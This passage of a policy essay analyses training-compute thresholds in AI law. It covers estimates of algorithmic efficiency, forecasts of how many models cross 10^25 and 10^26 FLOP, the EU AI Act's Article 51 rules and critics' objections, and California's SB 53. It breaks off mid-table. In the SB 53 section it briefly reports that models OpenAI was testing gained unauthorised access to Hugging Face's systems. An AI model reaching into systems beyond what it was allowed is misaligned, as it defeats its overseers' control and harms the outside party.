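
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. The other two terms are the errors due to limited parameters and limited data. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the date, so that a 2020 model performs as if it had more parameters and data than a 2015 model of the same size. Because compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and data each double every 17 months, effective compute quadruples in that time and so doubles every 8.5 months.

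"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of an equation for predicting a model's loss, checking each against models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is wide partly because newer models also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its compute.

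From 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a 22,000-fold saving. But Ho and colleagues point out that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in their data, and they warn that recent innovations might bring little benefit to much smaller models. Their estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning training.

### Faster estimates since 2023

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its single capability scale instead of loss. In the three Meta families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models that were not distilled, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, and halves every 4.6 months. The plausible range runs from no yearly saving to 50-fold,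 mainly because the 0.168 slope is so uncertain. Using the slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives an estimate of 20-fold.

Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed halved about every 7 months. The true halving time may be shorter. They overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute, and if they did the same for other recent mixture-of-experts models, newer models would look less efficient than they are.

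The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, reports a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis includes post-training and follows only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year, halving every two to three months.

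Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that the choice of models explains much of this gap. The team also tracked the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute used for that model fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, a halving time of less than five months. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, halving every two months. The most efficient models matter more than the average to a regulator worried about missing capable models, because even one unusually efficient model could go undetected. But 15% is a low score, and compute may not fall as quickly for the capabilities that worry regulators.

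*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four earlier estimates into a halving time of about 9 months, with a range of roughly 4 to 20. The paper is about whether AI could speed up AI research by itself, which depends on the cost of running models, so it gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of answers. The combined figure is therefore only a rough guide to efficiency gains in training.

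### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates express progress as one rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single rate makes sense by retraining small models with and without individual innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The baseline was an LSTM, the main design for language models before transformers. Together the innovations brought a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have brought if their separate effects multiplied.

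The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the part of the loss that compute can reduce falls as C^−0.05 with an old design and as C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute in units of 10^16 FLOP. The two designs do equally well at 10^16 FLOP. Above that, the new design needs only C^(5/6) to match the old design at C, which reduces compute by a factor of C^(1/6). The new design therefore saves nothing when the old one uses 10^16 FLOP, but it saves a factor of 10 at 10^22 and a factor of 100 at 10^28. Because of a small difference in exponents, an innovation that is very valuable to a developer training at large scale can be worthless to one training at small scale.

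Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data cuts it by 3.7, and the remaining innovations cut it by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, which would mean the compute needed halved about every two and a half years. The 3,360-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since none of the models they trained had more than 29 million parameters.

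This finding makes it hard to choose a yearly correction for a legal threshold, because the correction depends on how much compute the capability originally took and on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. An estimate for 2012 to 2023 includes the switch to transformers, which developers cannot repeat, so it is a poor guide to how much compute they will save next year.

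A strong enough bias towards large scale would make a compute threshold more reliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Each capability would then require a minimum amount of compute that no innovation could reduce, and a threshold set at that amount would cover every model with that capability.

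Mertens and colleagues found a different pattern in released models, where efficiency made the most difference below the frontier. Small models now match much larger old ones. Both results can be true because Gundlach and colleagues studied pre-training up to 2023, while the released models also benefited from later post-training and from distillation, which is especially useful to small models. Pre-training innovations may favour large developers while distillation favours small ones, in which case a single correction for efficiency would be wrong for both.

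### What 10^25 FLOP becomes after three years

If the halving time stays constant, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t months is

C(t) = C0 · 2^(−t/h)

Here C0 is the compute needed at the start and h is the halving time in months. If h is 9 months, the compute needed halves four times in three years, so a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take a sixteenth of that, or about 6×10^23 FLOP. The table applies the formula to each estimate.

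| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time (months) | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 11 | 1×10^24 |
| Tadepalli | four estimates pooled, half the weight on running models | 9 (range 4–20) | 6×10^23 (range 2×10^22 to 3×10^24) |
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 5×10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 7 | 3×10^23 |
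| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | the most capable models | 4.6 | 4×10^22 |
| MIRI | record-holders, 2023–2025 | 2–3 | 4×10^19 to 2×10^21 |

The last row probably reflects the limits of the formula more than the future of AI. A single A100 chip running at peak speed performs 4×10^19 FLOP in less than two days, and it is hard to believe that anyone could train such a model on one chip in that time. A rate measured over two years among record-holders may not hold for three years at a high level of capability.

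Two models suggest that the middle of the table is about right. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which put it below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeded. That is 6.4 times less compute, which corresponds to a halving time of about 8 months. V3 was also the better model, as it outscored even GPT-4o on several tests, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4. For this pair, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must therefore have had a halving time shorter than 8 months.

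### How many models cross a fixed line

Developers' spending, however, increases the number of covered models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch AI's records of notable models to project how each year's releases will be spread across levels of training compute, then counts the models above each compute threshold.

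Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method for 10^26 FLOP. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from the money spent on chips, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. These have recently grown by factors of about 3, 1.3 and 1.13 a year, which multiply to close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI assumes for the largest run. It then projects the number of notable models, which has grown by 18% a year, and distributes their training compute below that of the largest run in roughly the historical pattern, with a few models near the top and many far below.

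In the median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. A law that counted every substantially modified version would cover more models. The forecasts also exclude models that are not notable, which has little effect on the count near the frontier but greatly reduces it at lower compute levels. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

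Epoch AI's public list of actual models has 33 at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The list ends in mid-2025, so it gives only a minimum for 2026 and can't be used to test the 2026 forecasts. Developers released the 33 models over a little more than two years, or about 15 a year. To reach the low end of Kumar and Manning's range, 103 models by the end of 2028, they would have to release about 20 a year, which is a modest acceleration. To reach the high end, 306, they would have to release nearly 80 a year.

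The list is less informative for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above it, but eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used a figure about 60 times higher, so the two sources place it on opposite sides of the threshold. For several models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. These estimates can help count the models above a threshold, but they can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

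### Covering more models while missing others

A threshold has not necessarily become too low just because it covers more models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a policy commentary, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and calls the result a compliance tax on developers of harmless models. But if efficiency keeps rising, most models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be more capable than Grok-3, the first model known to cross that threshold. If Grok-3's capabilities were reason enough to examine it, the same reason will apply to those models.

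Suppose a law targets a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, and an average model had this ability at 10^25 FLOP when the law began. If the compute needed halves every 9 months, an average model has the ability at 6×10^23 FLOP three years later, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses the dangerous models trained with compute between the two figures. Few models above the threshold are harmless by then. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would lack the ability only if it were more than 16 times less efficient than average. If efficiency varies as much as it did among the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, about 3% of models trained with that much compute would lack the ability, compared with half at the start. After efficiency has risen this much, nearly all of the threshold's errors are dangerous models that it misses.

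The AI Act's standard is relative, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. If the largest run started at 10^25 FLOP, a model just above that threshold three years later would have less than 1% of the compute of the largest run, and most such models would be ordinary. But the threshold could still miss an efficient model close to the frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a likely example, since it matched GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks and may have used less than 10^25 FLOP. Under a relative standard, a fixed threshold can therefore cover more ordinary models over time and also miss a greater number of advanced ones.

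### Lowering the line or tying it to the frontier

Legislators could lower the threshold as efficiency rises, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold for this reason. But it is difficult to choose how far to lower it. Even without MIRI's estimate, the central figures in the table imply an adjusted threshold anywhere from 4×10^22 to 1×10^24 FLOP after three years. The lower threshold would have covered more than 324 models in May 2025, many of them from universities and small companies. The regulator would also be working from old data, because researchers can measure an efficiency gain only after someone has trained the models that show it.

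Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold, enforced by monitoring large groups of chips. As efficiency rises, governments must lower the threshold, but this eventually stops working because developers can train a dangerous model on a group of chips too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Barnett therefore wants governments to also restrict research that raises efficiency, which is far more intrusive than the reporting and evaluation that current thresholds trigger.

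The other fix is to define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far, which keeps regulators' workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is similar, at 11 models, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

However, one developer's unusually large run can raise a relative threshold enough to exempt other developers' models. On Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 4.6×10^25. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, only six would remain above it: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would drop below it without having changed. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest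 run, which developers often keep secret, and a developer planning a model could not be sure what the threshold would be when training ended. Setting the threshold once a year would solve the last problem but not the others.

These repairs move the threshold in opposite directions. Over three years, adjusting for a 9-month halving time lowers a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 6×10^23, while adjusting for fivefold annual growth at the frontier raises it to 1.25×10^27, 2,000 times higher. A regulator concerned with a fixed danger needs the lower figure, and one concerned with new and untested capabilities can justify the higher one. A law could serve both purposes with two thresholds, requiring full evaluations above the higher one and a short report of test results above the lower one. The report would have to take little work to prepare and read, because hundreds of models would need one.

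## The first legal thresholds and the case for compute as a first filter

The United States and the European Union were the first to put compute thresholds into force. Their thresholds differ by a factor of ten and carry very different duties. The duties matter as much as the number, because a correlation between compute and capability that is strong enough to decide who must file a report may be far too weak to decide who can release a model.

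### Reporting above 10^26 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

Heim and Koessler write that the order required a company to tell the government when it was training such a model or planning to. The company also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order did not require this testing, but a company with no results to share would have looked irresponsible, so the reporting duty put pressure on companies to test.

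When the order came out, no known model exceeded the general threshold, but the biological threshold was much closer to existing models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold and that many others came within a factor of ten, without seeming clearly riskier than earlier models. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds make sense in biology, where evidence on scaling is sparse and data quality matters more.

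President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month, so no model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have crossed the general threshold.

### How the European presumption works

The EU's AI Act attaches heavier duties to a lower threshold. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

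The law presumes that a model meets the first of these tests, having high-impact capabilities, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission long before there is a model to test.

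The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. An open-source developer also loses an exemption from some of the paperwork required for other general-purpose models. According to the guidelines, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

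A provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notification, but it bears the burden of proving that its model is an exception. The obvious argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the guidelines ask for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Good safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses a systemic risk when its provider has taken precautions. The provider has to keep managing that risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider, which has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

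The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and, according to Heim and Koessler, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

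The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new Act. The law mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Heim and Koessler suspect that the inclusion of hardware is a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP but does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

The first revision of the Act did not change the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported in November that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had criticised the proposed amendments for failing to raise an "outdated compute threshold". The final law, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, did not raise it either. The European Commission's *Article 51* page marks amended passages and shows none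 in this article, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### What goes into the total

The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. A provider generally counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later training and the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A provider that starts from another model's parameters also counts the compute used to train them.

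Providers may leave evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something out of their compute totals. For distillation, the EU has compromised by having a student model's total include the compute used to generate the teacher's private outputs, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Outputs that are already public are not counted, so two identical students could have slightly different totals if one developer generated the examples and the other downloaded them.

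Under these rules, some more capable models still have lower compute counts than less capable ones. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 only when experiments are included, the European count still puts GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's small distilled models also stay far below the threshold, however much compute R1 took to train.

The European Commission treats all later work by the same provider on a pre-trained model as part of the same model. The provider has to keep a running total of compute, but it does not start a new procedure with every update. This addresses a practical worry of Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training compute, partly because developers fine-tune a model many times and would otherwise have to measure and report each version.

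A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of a legal threshold instead. That limit is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

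The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 6×10^20 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and 6×10^19 for one with 10 billion. A fixed limit between those figures would apply only to the developer fine-tuning the larger model, even though both developers used the same data.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 is well above the limit. If 85% of its compute came after the base model, the modification took 5.7 times as much compute as the original. Such cases are rare, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

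### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by comparing compute with the other things a regulator could measure. Training compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The early estimate matters if the regulator wants the model protected from theft during training. Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code.

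Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26. They call their rental price optimistic, and at the price DeepSeek paid for V3, the 10^25 run would cost nearer $20 million. At either price, the threshold spares most universities and small companies, and the regulator does not have to define a small company. But this advantage fades because the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $7 million now would cost $700,000 in about seven years.

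Capability tests are closer to what the regulator cares about, but they need a trained model and a lot of work, and they can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic efficiency and would correct much of the drift that comes with better methods. But someone must first measure the model's performance, and publishing the figure could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

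The case for compute is therefore that it is cheap and early, and Heim and Koessler do not pretend that it is accurate. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. Suppose that each quantity depends only on the one before it and that all the relationships are linear. The correlations then multiply, so three links of 0.8 give

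0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

between compute and risk. The 0.8 is invented, but it shows how quickly a chain of fairly good proxies becomes a poor one. The last link may be the weakest, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be only a first filter. Developers who cross it should have to inform the regulator and test their models. They may also have to take precautions such as better security, as long as they can drop them if the tests find no danger. Other areas of law use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a website with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, although reaching that number does not itself make it dangerous. Heim and Koessler think most rules for AI should not depend on compute at all. Bias in hiring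 depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright infringement can involve a model of any size.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain why a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Other industries often base that decision on a limit on harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, it is unacceptable for a plant to have more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing a given member of the public. A limit of 10^25 FLOP specifies neither a probability nor an amount of harm. If a government banned every model above it and permitted the rest, it would ban Llama 3.1 405B and permit the stronger DeepSeek-V3 without testing it.

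Koessler and colleagues would ideally base such decisions on risk estimates, but consider them too unreliable for now. They recommend that developers rely mainly on capability tests and use risk estimates to help choose which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Compute would only determine which models get this attention. The paper supports Heim and Koessler's view, but not independently, because Koessler co-wrote both papers and all four authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

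Some critics accept compute thresholds for limited purposes. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls them fine for getting large laboratories to talk to the government, which was the main purpose of the US order, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposes costs on developers. The European duties are harder to justify because they go beyond reporting, though they do not stop a company from releasing its model. Heim and Koessler think the duty to reduce risks is defensible if what a provider has to do depends on its test results, and they want that condition written into the codes of practice that spell out the Act's duties.

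### Objections and replies

Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, concludes that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turns her essay into advice for policymakers.

She argues first that small models now often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

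These comparisons exaggerate the problem for a compute threshold because they are based on parameter counts. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of 3.8×10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B and 6.3×10^24 for Llama 3 70B. If Meta trained Llama 3 8B on the same data as the 70B model, it took about 7×10^23 FLOP, so Falcon, with 22 times as many parameters, used only about five times as much compute. The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that reversals over a fivefold gap are common. Both models are also below the general thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

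Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust, and that using less compute with the same methods still reduces capability. This is a good answer to the Falcon and Llama example but a weaker one to DeepSeek-V3, which overtook Llama 3.1 405B within five months while staying below the European threshold.

Hooker's second objection is that nobody has justified the thresholds. A regulator would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears to choose a threshold scientifically, and researchers are bad at predicting this. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict performance on particular tasks. Code generation has improved fairly predictably with scale, but other abilities have improved erratically. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models.

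Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators can use FLOP counts as a first filter. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 covers the models whose abilities people understand least, and the regulator does not need to know in advance which of them are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new risks will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, because leading companies keep scaling up.

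This seems right about where an ability first appears, but a regulator also has to worry about later developers, who may be able to reach it below the threshold as methods improve. The reply is therefore a better argument for a threshold meant to give early warning than for one meant to contain a known danger.

A third objection is that training compute doesn't capture gains made after pre-training. Hooker cites estimates that later techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler use the same estimates and suggest that a regulator set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for such gains. They doubt that these techniques would let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A tenfold margin would match Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training, but would be much too small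 for its upper estimate of 100-fold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) extends the objection. A user might raise a model to the level of models above the threshold by letting it compute for longer on each problem. A threshold that included this compute would depend on how each customer runs the model, which the developer cannot know before release. Under Heim and Koessler's filter, the only good remedy is to evaluate models with their best available tools and settings, but this only helps with models that the regulator already examines.

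Hooker also objects that the laws do not say how to count operations. She asks, for example, whether a mixture-of-experts model's total should include every expert or only the active ones, and recommends including all of them. Both methods give the same training total if they include only the operations each expert performs. The Commission's guidelines now settle many of the other cases, but they cannot remove developers' incentive to report a lower count whenever the count has legal consequences.

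Some of her points are about the limits of any single number. A compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to reach the same performance in each, so a threshold may penalise its developer. Both errors are acceptable in a first filter. The Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model because it wants to check them, and the developer of the multilingual model can submit its benchmark results as a rebuttal.

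As an alternative, Hooker proposes examining the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of median income, so the line moves as incomes do. In 2025, using this method instead of a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have made little difference to the regulator's workload. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May of that year, and 5–10% of those is 16 to 32, while its list had 33 models above 10^25 by the middle of the year. The two methods could select different models, though, since an efficient model would rank higher on an index than on compute. The regulator also cannot compute the index until the models exist, so it loses the early warning that a compute threshold gives.

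Gupta and colleagues object that compute thresholds ignore data. They point out that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. A small model with the right data can also beat a large one. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions when it had special fine-tuning and documents to consult.

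One of their main examples is that vision transformers became more accurate on ImageNet in under a year while the FLOPs they needed fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. These are evidently forward-pass FLOPs for a single image, although the paper defines FLOPs as the total used in training. Training the larger model for 300 passes through 1.2 million images would take about 3 × 1.76×10^10 × 3.6×10^8 = 1.9×10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/500,000 of the European threshold. The example shows that designs improve, but not how much training compute fell, since that also depends on the training recipe.

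Article 51 does not cover specialised models such as UniLSeg, however much compute their training used, because they are not general-purpose. Lowering the threshold would not change that, so lawmakers who want to cover a dangerous specialised tool have to do so separately. The Llama example is more relevant because it concerns a general-purpose model that its users have improved with data.

Gupta and colleagues want regulators to examine datasets, filter out dangerous material and apply existing laws on sensitive information. This could work well for personal data or classified documents, which a model cannot repeat if it has never seen them. It would work less well for knowledge that a model can piece together. In their own example, a system given ordinary physics and chemistry textbooks could work out how to build a toy rocket. Regulators would also still have to decide whose data to inspect,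 and data quality is much harder to quantify than compute. Data rules and compute thresholds are more compatible than the paper suggests, and the EU already lists data among its criteria for designation.

### Where the European rules can tolerate a weak correlation

Because compute correlates only weakly with capability, a compute threshold covers some models needlessly and misses others. The EU lets providers rebut needless coverage and lets regulators designate missed models. Designation is the weaker remedy because the provider of a missed model, unlike one contesting needless coverage, has no reason to come forward.

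Rebuttal works well as long as it is rare. The law provides for exceptions, and the Commission examines each case separately. But it compares models with the most advanced ones at the time, so more providers will have a good argument as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If most of them are far behind the frontier by then, exceptions will be the norm, and the Commission will have to process many rebuttals or raise the threshold.

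The guidelines also let compute count twice, first in triggering the presumption and again when the Commission considers a rebuttal. At that stage, the Commission takes into account how far the model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with benchmark results and other evidence. This is reasonable if compute is a strong sign of capability, but if it is a weak one, the same poor evidence counts twice against an inefficient model with a very large total. The Commission could avoid this by giving good test results much more weight.

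Designation has more to do as the correlation gets weaker. Suppose that the threshold catches a share s of the models that should concern the regulator, and that designation finds a share d of the rest. The share that escapes both is

(1 − s) × (1 − d)

In the bell-curve example of image networks, a correlation of 0.73 gave an s of about 0.4 for the top 5%. To miss at most one concerning model in ten, the Commission would then have to find five of every six concerning models that the threshold missed. If s were 0.9, the threshold alone would meet that target.

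High-impact models trained below the compute threshold are difficult to find because the duty to notify depends almost entirely on compute. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, including one trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, and its provider in principle has the same duties as providers of models above the threshold. But until the Commission adds other indicators, the guidelines recognise only two triggers for notification: crossing the threshold, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of an efficient new model therefore does not have to notify the Commission, which must discover the model from public benchmarks or an alert. Some of the criteria for designation, such as the number of users, can only be measured after release, which may be too late to control who has a model with downloadable parameters.

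The rule for modified models relies even more heavily on compute, on the assumption that a modification using less than a third of the original compute usually leaves a model's capabilities and risks much the same. DeepSeek's work is strong evidence against this. Reasoning training added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours, and distillation added only about 0.1% to the compute of small Qwen models, yet both brought large gains in mathematics. If an outside company made such a change to a systemic-risk model, the one-third criterion would not make it the provider of the modified model. The Commission could still act, because it calls the criterion indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk. But it would have to measure that change directly, because the compute used would be too small to flag it.

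The Commission could bring in efficient models that used less compute without moving the threshold. It already has the power to add benchmarks to Article 51, and a high score could then trigger notification just as a high compute total does. Compute would still give early warning of the largest training runs. Developers would have to test models below 10^25 FLOP for this to work, but many of them publish benchmark results anyway.

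## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

California put the 10^26 FLOP figure back into American law eight months after President Trump revoked the federal order. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes developers of the largest models publish information about them and report serious incidents to the state. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

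The law's definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded the Hugging Face incident at any compute threshold, though some accounts blame the threshold. A disclosure Anthropic made in December 2026 provides better evidence that 10^26 FLOP misses important models.

### What SB 53 counts and requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention teacher models' training, so the total for a student model distilled from a teacher appears to include only the student's own operations.

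California's definition depends on compute alone. A developer cannot contest the classification with poor benchmark results, as it could in the EU, and the state cannot designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

Companies that modify someone else's model seem to have fewer duties in California than in Europe. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 FLOP to further train another developer's model, which originally took 2×10^26. Under the European guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model because it has used more than a third of the original compute. Under the most natural reading of SB 53, it is not a frontier developer, even though training the modified model took 2.8×10^26 FLOP in total.

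The stricter duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model | yes | yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
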